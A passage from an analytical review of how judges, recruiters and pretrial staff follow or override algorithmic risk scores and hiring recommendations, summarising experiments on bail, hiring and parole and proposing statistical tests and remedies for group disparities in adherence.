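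The profiles in the bail experiments had only seven facts and sometimes a score, so participants may have relied more on race or the score than they would with a full case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory studies simplify the information a real judge has, which may include a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. In the same review, they conclude that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on actual bail and sentencing decisions. A 30-point reversal between rich and poor defendants should therefore not be used to predict decisions in any court.

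Participants also know that someone is studying them. In the second bail experiment, 4.4 percent said they had taken race into account and 2.2 percent said they had deliberately ignored it. The rest did not mention race, but it may still have affected their decisions. A name is a subtler cue than a stated race, but a Moroccan name may suggest a religion, a social class or a recent migration as well as an ethnicity. Some readers will not notice the name. An experimenter can reduce the problem by using several names for each group and asking other people beforehand what each name suggests.

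The stakes also differ. Mechanical Turk workers could earn up to $2 extra for accurate predictions, and a session of 25 defendants took about 20 minutes. Their answers sent nobody to jail, and no newspaper would blame them if a release ended badly. In Kentucky, elected judges may have departed from lenient advice because they feared that blame. If so, staged cases leave out one of the main causes an evaluator would want to find. Staged cases also cannot show how people use a tool after months with it, when they have learned how it tends to behave or stopped paying attention to it.

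The sample sizes are a more basic limit. With dismissal rates like those in the second Dutch study, an experiment needs about 2,100 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3.7-point gap between the names. To have the same chance of detecting a 3.7-point difference between the gap under algorithmic advice and the gap under human advice, it needs about 8,500, more than nine times as many as took part in that study. An experimenter could get the same precision from fewer people by giving each one many cases, as the bail experiments did, or by choosing files on which opinion is evenly divided. But people who judge many cases have more chances to notice what the researcher is varying.

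## Hiring

Unlike judges and call screeners, recruiters usually pick a few people from a ranked list, so following the advice means inviting the people at the top. A recruiter with four interview slots who invites the sixth candidate must pass over one of the first four. Each such override is harsh on one person and lenient to another. If recruiters tend to pass over women in favor of men, each swap reduces the number of women invited and increases the number of men. As with detained defendants, nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and employers reject most of the people who apply.

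### A balanced top ten

Suppose two recruiters each receive a list of ten candidates, five men and five women, and can interview four.

| Rank | First list | Invited | Second list | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Yes | Man | Yes |
| 2 | Woman | No | Man | Yes |
| 3 | Man | Yes | Woman | Yes |
| 4 | Woman | Yes | Man | Yes |
| 5 | Woman | No | Woman | No |
| 6 | Man | Yes | Woman | No |
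| 7 | Woman | No | Man | No |
| 8 | Man | No | Woman | No |
| 9 | Man | No | Man | No |
| 10 | Woman | No | Woman | No |

Both recruiters interview three men and one woman. The first recruiter's list had two men and two women in the top four, but the recruiter passed over the woman in second place and invited the man in sixth. The second recruiter followed the ranking exactly, so the imbalance came from the order of the list. Reordering the list would fix the second case but not the first, where the order was already balanced. An audit of the tool's output alone, of the kind New York City's audit law requires, could pass both lists if it counted only who reached the top ten.

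### Balanced lists and fair rankings

Some platforms try to make the list of candidates fair. LinkedIn has adjusted its recruiter search so that each page has the same proportion of women as the full set of matching profiles. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether a balanced list leads to balanced choices. More than 4,900 people on Mechanical Turk each read about eight fictional candidates for a job and picked four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned the candidates' genders at random and made each list 25, 50 or 75 percent female. Participants saw no score or recommendation, so the experiment measures the effect of the list, not overrides.

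If gender made no difference, the chance of picking k women from a list of four women and four men would be:

P(k) = C(4, k)·C(4, 4 − k) / C(8, 4)

A participant choosing four people at random from a list of four women and four men has a 1 in 70 chance of picking all four women, so one or two in every 100 would be expected to do so. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 in every 100 did. Women made up 60 percent of the doctors picked for that specialty and 58 percent of the nannies. In ten of the 14 professions, however, choices from the balanced list were close to what chance would produce. These included plumbers and orthopaedic surgeons, few of whom are women in real life. Choices for urologists and dermatologists leaned slightly towards men, but with 14 professions tested, neither result is strong evidence of a preference.

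Peng and colleagues also report that participants rarely showed bias in their first choice. But for obstetrician-gynaecologists, women were 59 percent of first choices, almost the same as their share of all four choices. The first-choice result is not significant (p = 0.07), mainly because there are only a quarter as many choices.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, did give participants a ranking to follow or ignore. They asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose four of ten workers for each of three jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with records taken from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Participants saw the list in TaskRabbit's order, in a random order, or in the order of a "fair ranking" algorithm, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. Other participants saw the same lists with the genders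 swapped, so that three men had the women's records and positions. The table gives the minority's share of the four choices.

| Job | Women, TaskRabbit's order | Women, fair order | Men, TaskRabbit's order | Men, fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 23.3% | 28.5% | 26.2% | 30.9% |
| Event staffing | 29.9% | 32.4% | 25.4% | 27.6% |
| Shopping | 28.5% | 32.9% | 25.6% | 28.7% |

On average, the fair order raised women's share of the selections from about 27 to 31 percent. If participants had taken the top four, it would have risen from 8 to 50 percent. The actual increase was much smaller because participants also judged the records for themselves. A random order produced more than half of the fair order's increase, raising women's share to about 30 percent.

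The records also affected how much the fair order helped. In one list, the women had completed far fewer jobs than most of the men, and the fair order raised their share for moving work only from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. In another, where the women's records were similar to the men's but TaskRabbit had ranked the women last, the share rose from 11.9 to 21.6 percent.

Because the swapped lists attached the same advice to women and to men, Sühr and colleagues could test for selective adherence. Participants favoured men for moving and women for the other two jobs, but responded to the ranking much the same way for both. The fair order added 5.2, 2.5 and 4.4 points for women in the three jobs and 4.7, 2.2 and 3.1 points for men, a difference that was not significant. The gender gaps seem to come from participants' ideas about who suits each job, not from uneven trust in the ranking.

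Some participants were also trying to be fair in their own way. In about 12 percent of a sample of 100 written explanations, participants said they had deliberately balanced the genders. A few had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in the next. An auditor who looked at each job separately would have counted both decisions as biased.

### Two models with different effects

A later experiment, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), compared people alone, models alone and the two together. Participants read eight real professional biographies with the names removed, four from each of two similar occupations. Their task was to pick out the four from one occupation, such as the surgeons from a mix of surgeons and physicians. Each set of four had two women and two men. Some participants had no help, while others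 saw the picks of a neural network, a simpler model that weighs individual words, or a "model" that chose at random.

The table gives the share of women whom participants or models correctly picked, minus the share of men, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a significant gap.

| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with network | Word model alone | People with word model |
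|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 9* | 11* | 3 | 23* | 15* |
| Teacher | 10* | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Physician | −2 | 9* | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |

For surgeons, people who used the word model ended up with the same 16-point gap in favour of men as the model itself. People who used the neural network had no significant gap in any occupation. Peng and colleagues conclude that the network reduced human bias, but the evidence for this is weak. For paralegals, people alone had a gap of 9 points and the network alone one of 11. If participants had combined their own judgement with the network's picks in the same way for women and men, the gap would have been between 9 and 11 points, but it was 3. Participants may have followed the network differently depending on the candidate's gender. But each figure is based on only about 400 women and 400 men, so a fall from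 9 to 3 could easily be due to chance.

The word model also made people more accurate. Participants correctly picked 61 percent of the surgeons on their own, 68 percent with the neural network and 74 percent with the word model. The network performed better alone, but people followed the word model more. Depending on the occupation, they accepted 70 to 81 percent of the word model's wrong answers, compared with 50 to 66 percent of the network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people could more easily guess how the word model worked. They report these rates by occupation and model but not by the candidate's gender, so the rates cannot show selective adherence.

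### Following biased advice evenly

A group gap can also arise when people follow biased advice equally closely whichever group it favours. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in an experiment with 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Four candidates were qualified, with résumés of similar quality; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant had therefore chosen two candidates from one group and one from the other.

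Participants believed the recommendations came from an AI system, but the researchers had set them in advance. Some were neutral, some recommended candidates from only one group, and others had a moderate bias based on how often three real language models had preferred white candidates in a simulation. The table covers high-status jobs such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | Trials in which participants chose more white candidates |
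|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% |
| Recommend only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Recommend only the other group | 9% |

The advice moved choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. For low-status jobs, participants chose more white candidates in 85 percent of trials when the system recommended only white candidates, and in 14 percent when it recommended only the other group. The results did not differ significantly by whether the other group was Black, Asian or Hispanic.

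Because everyone had to choose at least one person from each group, the 90 percent figure means that each white candidate had a 95 percent chance of an interview and each candidate from the other group had a 55 percent chance. It is not white candidates' share of the interviews, but the gap between equally qualified people is still large.

The design probably encouraged people to follow the advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to prefer any of them, and the recommendation could serve as a tie-breaker. Real recruiters often see clearer differences, though they also work fast. Even participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant sometimes followed them. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, the most biased advice shifted choices by 4 percent on average when it matched racial stereotypes, but by 49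 percent when it went against them. Selective adherence in the original sense predicts the opposite pattern. This finding was exploratory and came from a subgroup, so it needs repeating.

An employer that follows algorithmic advice evenly for men and women can produce the same gap between them as one that follows it unevenly, but the two cases need different remedies. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to each of two employers, and each employer has 200 interview slots.

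| | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women recommended | 140 and 60 | 100 and 100 |
| Recommended men and women invited | 75% and 75% | 90% and 70% |
| Other men and women invited | 25% and 25% | 30% and 10% |
| Total invited | 120 men, 80 women | 120 men, 80 women |
| Total if recruiters always followed the advice | 140 men, 60 women | 100 men, 100 women |

Employer 1's recruiters treat the model's advice the same way for men and women, so the interview gap comes from the model. Requiring recruiters to follow the advice more closely would double the gap, so the employer needs to correct the model or stop using it. Employer 2's model recommends men and women equally, and the gap comes from how recruiters use its advice. Following the advice more consistently would help, but correcting the model would not. An auditor who knew only the number of interviews could not tell which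 employer had which problem.

### Professionals who ignored a warning about bias

Wilson and colleagues recruited members of the public, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well at the sums or repaid more.

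About a third of the participants had no advice. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models at the same low rate. Even when a model strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The advice still affected whom they chose. Participants without advice favoured women, those advised by the fair model showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not remove bias by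 nationality.

Human oversight thus failed to correct the generic model's bias, although participants rejected its strongest advice almost half the time. Frequent overrides do not remove a bias if people make them for reasons unrelated to it. The overrides also cost participants money. In the hiring task, participants advised by the generic model chose applicants who had solved 60 sums on average, while the applicants it recommended had solved 65. For the fair model, the figures were 60 and 61. These figures may overstate the models' advantage, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

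In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether people used the advice to support their own preferences. Participants had said beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with none. If people had followed advice only when they liked it, preferences should have had a stronger effect among those with the generic model.

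The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes participants as following the generic model more often when they shared its preferences. Both statements can be true. Suppose advice to hire a man raises everyone's chance of choosing him by 5 points. Someone who prefers men goes from 60% to 65%, and someone who prefers women goes from 40% to 45%. The first person agrees with the advice more often, but the advice influences both equally.

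In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants explained how they made such decisions at work. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model.

### Evidence from real employers

Few studies use real hiring decisions, because employers seldom share their records. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the study by Wilson and colleagues, as saying that access to such data is "almost impossible". The best-known exception is *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studies 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an early abstract by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so locations that already had it can be compared with those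 that did not.

Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. Those who seemed to do so more often made worse hires on average than managers with similar applicants. If managers had overridden the test mainly because they knew something it missed, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many overrides came from bias or error. The study shows that discretion led to worse hires, but it does not separate overrides by applicant group. It therefore cannot show who lost jobs as a result, or whether a manager made bad exceptions equally for all groups or only for one.

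In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) studies résumé screening and argues that whether a model trained on recruiters' past decisions can avoid their biases depends on how inconsistent the recruiters were. Suppose recruiters interview most applicants from famous universities and, on days when they are less strict, a few from elsewhere. If those few do just as well, a model trained on the results can give the university less weight than recruiters did. If recruiters had never interviewed them, the model would have no such evidence and might copy the bias. The theory explains why a model's advice may be fairer than the decisions it was trained on, but it does not address whether recruiters then follow that advice equally for each group.

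Advice can also narrow a gap in practice. In field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that evaluators without AI scores rated female applicants lower than male applicants, and showing evaluators the scores closed this gap. This result does not show that evaluators followed the scores unevenly, because scores more favourable to women than the evaluators' own judgements would narrow the gap even if evaluators weighted them equally for everyone.

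Researchers can get around the missing outcomes by following applicants after they leave the hiring process. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, tracks how applicants later fared in the job market. An AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did. Success elsewhere is an imperfect measure, because other employers may share the recruiters' biases. If they reject good applicants from one group, a recruiter who did the same will look accurate.

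### Recruiters who use language models

Large language models now do some of the screening that older tools did, and they have their own biases. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment with résumés in which An and colleagues (2025) found that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. If recruiters follow such advice as evenly across groups as Wilson's participants did, they will pass on both effects. An evaluator who compared only men with women, or only Black with white applicants, could miss the combination, because higher scores for Black women might offset lower scores for Black men in the average for Black applicants.

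Adherence is harder to measure when the model does not recommend anyone. Some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed used job criteria that a model had written. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for failing one of these criteria has not followed or overridden a recommendation about that person, but the model has still influenced the decision. Override rates cannot capture this influence. An employer could measure it by having recruiters assess the same applicants with human-written and model-written criteria, and comparing who gets an interview in each group.

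## Finding the cause and testing a remedy

Suppose judges follow advice to release for 90 percent of white defendants and 75 percent of Black defendants. Prejudice could produce this difference, but so could real warnings in police reports, fear of bad headlines or local habits at one courthouse. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Training judges to resist stereotypes will do little if each judge already treats both groups alike and the gap comes from differences between judges, as most of it did in Kentucky.

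| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Remedy to test |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes about a group | Decisions change when only the name or race on a file changes | Hide group membership |
| Useful private information | People detained against the advice are riskier than their scores | Keep the overrides and add the information to the tool |
| Aims the score omits | Judges estimate the same risk but decide differently | Agree which aims may count |
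| Protection from blame | The gap changes with publicity, or with who takes responsibility | Share responsibility, or withhold borderline advice |
| Differences between offices | The gap disappears within each office | Use common definitions, training and displays |
| Distrust for some kinds of case | The gap disappears within each kind of case | Repair the tool for those cases or stop using it there |

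Causes can also combine. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, after someone on pretrial release was arrested for a violent crime, judges detained more non-white defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Fear of blame would explain the timing, but not why the change affected only one group.

### When judges invoke a score

Interviews help an evaluator decide which causes to test, though they can't measure how much each one contributes. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and spent 50 hours observing bail hearings in one of them. The judges tended to cite a risk score when it helped them defend a decision and to set it aside otherwise.

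Several judges feared that a defendant they had released would end up in the news, and felt no similar pressure over low-risk people they had detained. Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to legitimize punishment, but one of these judges, called Judge Hall in the study, sometimes cited the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. The study did not measure release decisions, so it does not show which use was more common.

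Another judge, Garcia, distrusted the score in certain kinds of cases. She rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also objected that scores didn't account for weapons, and Esthappan later watched her detain a low-scoring defendant who had carried a high-capacity magazine.

A policy like Garcia's on weapons can create a group gap without any judge considering race. Suppose judges follow release advice in 90% of cases without a gun charge and 40% of cases with one, regardless of the defendant's group. If gun cases make up 10% of group A's cases and 30% of group B's, judges follow release advice for 85% of group A and 75% of group B. Comparing defendants with the same charge would remove the gap. The evaluator would still need to check whether police and prosecutors bring gun charges evenly, and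 whether defendants facing gun charges are riskier than their scores suggest.

Time pressure affects adherence too. Judge Brown said he looked for the reasons behind a high score when he could, but found the number most useful when he had no time to read the file. Judges in three of the courts said a shortage of public defenders left many people without a lawyer. A lawyer can give the judge reasons to depart from a score, so high scores might go unchallenged more often in a group whose members are less likely to have a lawyer. An evaluator could test this by comparing defendants with and without lawyers before the same judge.

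### Overrides before the case reaches the judge

The staff who calculate a score also exercise discretion. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there complete a risk assessment, which produces a recommendation for the judge. They can override the recommendation if they give a written reason.

Two officers who recommended detention against the tool's advice had different motives. One worried that a homeless person who used heroin every day would die if released, a danger the tool does not count. The other recommended detention for people charged with rape so that nobody could blame the pretrial office if one of them attacked someone else, saying "let the judge override me". In a dataset, both decisions would appear as harsher overrides. The first officer might change course if the court could offer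 a treatment place, whereas the second might need protection from blame.

Officers also disagreed about the facts that go into the score. One counted a defendant as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer admitted to altering the answers on employment or drug use when a defendant was close to the cut-off, to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the altered answers.

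Officers can hide selective adherence when they adjust the answers they enter into the tool. Suppose the tool would recommend detention for 100 people in each of two groups if officers scored everyone by the manual. Officers adjust the answers for 20 people in group A and 5 in group B, so the tool recommends release for them instead. If judges then follow every recommendation, the records show perfect adherence for both groups, even though the officers' adjustments led to the release of 15 more people in group A than in group B. To detect this, a second officer could rescore a random sample of files without seeing the first officer's answers.

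Some defendants never receive a score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial staff suspected that some jail officers avoided arranging interviews by reporting that defendants had refused. A judge may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate. An evaluator who studies only scored cases will miss these defendants.

### A tool that judges ignored

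Low adherence can have causes other than distrust of the tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials about Pennsylvania's sentencing tool. The tool identifies low- and high-risk defendants without showing judges a score, and encourages the judge to order more information about them, usually a presentence report.

Judges mostly ignored the tool, and their main reasons were practical. Some didn't know where its advice would appear. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the reports contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant, while in some other counties the reports already included a different risk assessment. A report could take 60 days, which might keep a low-risk defendant in jail for longer. Many judges worried about racial bias, but Pruss found that this was a secondary reason for ignoring the tool.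 Most judges wanted more data when sentencing.

An evaluator should first check whether decision-makers saw the advice and could act on it. If a county with mostly white defendants displays the advice on the judge's screen and a more diverse county sends it by e-mail, adherence could differ by race across the state for that reason alone. Displaying the advice the same way in both counties would then be a better remedy than training judges about bias.

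### How advice changes the cost of a mistake

A recommendation can change a judge's decision even if the judge learns nothing from it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra penalty when a decision against the advice turns out badly. The penalty could be an audit, public criticism or private regret.

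Let D be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and R the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. If the judge estimates the risk of misconduct as p, release has an expected cost of p·R and detention an expected cost of (1 − p)·D. The judge therefore releases the defendant when:

p ≤ D / (D + R)

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and a bad release against that advice costs the judge an extra amount b. The rule becomes:

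p ≤ D / (D + R + b)

If D is 1 and R is 3, the judge releases anyone with a risk of up to 25%. If fear of blame adds 2 to R, that limit falls to about 17%. Suppose the judge's own estimate is 15% and the detention advice raises it to 20%. A judge who responds only to the information still releases the defendant, but one who also fears blame detains them.

Advice to release has the opposite effect, because an extra penalty for wrongly detaining someone despite that advice raises the limit. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in many settings, since nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

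In the model, fear of contradicting the algorithm makes people follow it too often and make too little use of what they know about the case. The results can be worse than with no advice. This conclusion assumes that the judge would otherwise weigh wrongful detention against wrongful release as society does. A judge who already detains too many people out of fear might decide better if advice to release took away some of the blame, as Albright argues about Kentucky.

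The model can easily be extended to include different groups. Suppose a judge expects an extra penalty of 2 if a white defendant released against the advice commits a crime, and 5 if the defendant is Black. The risk limits are then about 17% for white defendants and 11% for Black defendants. The judge will follow detention advice more often for Black defendants, even while believing that both groups are equally risky. Correcting the judge's beliefs about risk would not help, because the difference comes from the expected penalties.

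To test whether fear of blame leads judges to follow recommendations, a court could show them the score in every case and add a recommendation in a random half. If judges already know the score and the cut-off, the recommendation adds no information about risk, so any change in their decisions would come from its status as advice. The court could compare that change across groups. The change could also reflect a tendency to accept the default, so the court might also vary whether the written order attributes the decision to the judge or to a court policy.

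### An order for the tests

The easiest tests use existing records. An evaluator can start by comparing groups within the same office, before the same judge and for the same charge. If the gap between groups disappears, it came from differences between offices, judges or charges.

If a gap remains, the court can ask judges to write down a risk estimate before deciding each case in a sample. If judges give different estimates for two groups of defendants with the same scores, the cause is what the judges believe or know about the defendants. If the estimates match but the decisions differ, the likely causes are blame and other aims.

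Comparing judges' risk estimates with outcomes helps to separate stereotypes from useful information. Suppose judges estimate a 20% risk for white defendants and 28% for Black defendants with the same score. If the true rates, including an estimate for those detained, are 20% and 27%, judges probably know something that the score misses. If both rates are 20%, judges are overestimating the risk for Black defendants. Giving judges files that differ only in the defendant's race would show whether race itself causes the error. If the outcome measured is a new arrest, uneven policing could make the higher estimate for Black defendants look more justified than it is.

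To distinguish fear of blame from other aims, a test has to change who takes responsibility for the decision, as the test of written orders does. Judges who release parents so they can care for their children should do so whether or not the order carries the judge's name, while judges who fear criticism may decide differently depending on whether they are named.

Asking for an estimate can change the decision. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, the racial gap in the score's influence was smallest among people who made their own estimate first. The court should therefore choose at random which cases require an estimate and compare decisions in those cases with decisions in the rest. Recordings of meetings can add evidence without this problem, because researchers can use them to count how often staff look for faults in a score for each group. The Colorado caseworker transcripts would allow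 such a count.

### Advising only where advice helps

If people follow advice in the wrong cases, one remedy is to give it less often. Noti and Chen trained a model on 6,250 estimates that people had made in an earlier experiment, to predict when the algorithm's risk estimate would be more accurate than a person's. Participants first made their own estimate, and saw the algorithm's only if the model predicted it would help.

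In the full study, 1,096 participants each judged 50 defendants. The accuracy score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. The last column gives the difference in how often participants rated Black and white defendants as high risk, among defendants who behaved the same way.

| When participants saw the advice | Accuracy score | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 9.4 points |
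| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 10.2 points |
| Always | 0.770 | 15.2 points |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 14.5 points |
| When it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 13.8 points |

The last row is a hypothetical best case because it uses knowledge of what each defendant later did. The model was correct about whether to show the advice 74 percent of the time, and it showed the advice in 37 percent of cases.

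Showing advice selectively removed the racial gap in its influence, but the racial gap in final ratings was almost as wide as when people always saw advice, and wider than when they never did. One likely reason is that people gave the advice much more weight when they saw it less often. Its average influence was 0.81, compared with 0.32 when they always saw it. The algorithm alone had the widest racial gap in ratings, so participants may have followed its advice more evenly across racial groups but brought more of its gap into their own ratings.

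Participants with selective advice wrongly rated fewer defendants as high risk than those with constant advice, but they also missed more of the defendants who committed misconduct. Among defendants who behaved well, they rated 32 percent of Black defendants and 13 percent of white defendants as high risk, compared with 46 and 30 percent for participants with constant advice. The gap between Black and white defendants did not shrink.

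The wording of the message may explain part of the stronger response to selective advice. Participants who received selective advice read that their estimate was "likely to have high error", while those who received advice at random read a neutral message. But the random group also gave the advice a lot of weight (0.77), and within that group, people who saw advice less often followed it more closely.

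McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a related idea in a hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. They knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, but only 60 percent of the sales applicants were, so advice about engineers was useless. With advice designed for the cases where they were uncertain, participants made better decisions than they did with ordinary recommendations or on their own, and better decisions than the algorithm made alone.

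As the game shows, the most accurate recommendation is not always the most useful, because advice improves results only if it changes a decision that would have been wrong. A tool built on this principle could still help one group more than another, for example if decision-makers are uncertain mostly about white applicants and confidently wrong about Black applicants. Evaluators should therefore count, for each group, how many decisions the tool changed and how many of those changes were improvements.

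### Explaining the algorithm's bias

Another remedy is to warn people about bias in the advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 members of the public. They made simulated parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random. The profiles gave each group the same criminal histories and reoffending rates.

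For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which share was larger. The average gap fell from 27.1 percentage points to 18.8 with recommendations and 14.4 with the chart. The fall was statistically significant, and the corresponding gap between men and women also shrank.

However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. With fewer decisions, chance produces larger differences. If someone with no bias tosses a coin for m candidates from each group, the expected difference, ignoring direction, is:

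expected gap = C(2m, m) / 4^m

| Condition | Candidates per group | Gap expected by chance | Observed racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27.3 points | 27.1 points |
| With recommendation | 8 | 19.6 points | 18.8 points |
| With recommendation and chart | 16 | 14.0 points | 14.4 points |

Coin tosses would produce almost exactly the pattern that Daish and colleagues attribute to the chart. They report that a simulation before the study found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that the effect was large. The study therefore provides little evidence that the charts reduced bias. A fairer test would give every condition the same number of decisions and record which group each gap favoured.

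Most of the other results were null. Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions. The chart did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI (57 percent with it, 59 percent without), and it made the system harder to use. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45 to 63 percent, but many participants would have denied parole only a few times in the shortest condition, so their individual figures are unreliable.

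### Accountability and written reasons

People may think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify a decision. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, describes an experiment to test whether expecting to be held accountable reduces selective adherence. It repeats their earlier Dutch study, but randomly assigns some participants to an accountability condition before they decide. The abstract gives the design and hypothesis but no results. Such a study would need about 8,500 participants to detect the complete removal of a gap as small as the one in the earlier study.

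The effect of accountability depends on what people think others will criticise. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of blame makes people follow advice more. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found the opposite in a field experiment with 450 freelance workers who labelled images with AI help. An evaluator's ratings helped determine who would be invited back at double pay. Workers changed their answers to match the AI in 30.5 percent of cases when this was private, but in 26.2 percent when the evaluator could see how often they did so. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent when the evaluator could see this.

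The workers feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their strong work records did not help. Almog did not compare groups of cases, but the result is a warning for courts that plan to publish adherence rates. Judges might override good advice to look independent, and they might do so in the cases where an override attracts the least criticism.

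Requiring written reasons for overrides is a common form of accountability. Virginia has such a rule, and its guidelines also tell pretrial officers not to override more than 15 percent of recommendations. Officers can get around the rule by describing aggravating or mitigating facts to the court without recording a formal override. Some officers never overrode the tool, and the state questioned another about overriding it too often. Riley did not measure whether the rule changed decisions or gaps between groups.

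If judges must give reasons only when they override the algorithm's advice, following the advice takes less work than overriding it, even when the advice is wrong. If the algorithm is too harsh on one group, the extra work discourages judges from correcting it. A court could instead require a short reason for a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the advice. To find out which rule works best, it could randomly assign judges to give reasons for overrides only, for a random sample of all their decisions, or for no decisions.

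### Hiding group membership and giving feedback

Hiding group membership should help if decision-makers react to a name or a stated race. This is easiest where people decide from documents, as recruiters often do. A court could remove names, races and addresses from a random half of its files and compare the gap between groups in each half. If the gap stayed the same, the cause might lie in the charges, the score or differences between offices. Staff might also have guessed the group from the remaining details, so the evaluator should ask some of them to guess it and check how often they are right.

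Hiding this information from the person is different from removing it from the algorithm. Gillis and colleagues showed that removing it from the algorithm can leave the person's mistaken beliefs in place. Hiding race from a judge could also stop the judge from correcting for errors that affect one group, such as convictions that reflect heavier policing. But a judge who discounts old or minor convictions for everyone can correct some of that error without knowing anyone's race.

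Giving decision-makers individual feedback is a suitable remedy when the gap arises within their own decisions. A court could send each judge their override rates by group, with separate figures for release and detention advice. Rates based on few cases are unreliable. Suppose a judge receives 100 release recommendations for each group and overrides 10% for one and 20% for the other. The margin of error on the 10-point difference is also about 10 points. Among 50 judges who all treat the groups alike, two or three would still show a significant difference by chance.

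Judges could also receive feedback on outcomes, but they would never learn from it whom they had wrongly detained. Even complete feedback may not help. In Green and Chen's experiment, it did not narrow the racial gap in influence, and it made estimates less accurate.

Seeing an algorithm's answer after every decision can also teach people to abandon good judgments of their own. Noti and Chen's algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero. Participants without advice did so in 10.5 percent of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate learned to imitate it, and only 2 percent of their first guesses were zero. With selective advice, 11 percent of first guesses were still zero.

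### When forcing adherence helps

Making everyone follow the advice removes selective adherence by definition, but it improves decisions for a group only if the algorithm alone does better for that group than the combined system. In Kentucky, strict adherence would have reduced the racial gap in lenient bail from 9.3 points to 3.3. In Allegheny County, relying on the scores alone would have widened the gap in investigations from 9 points to 20.

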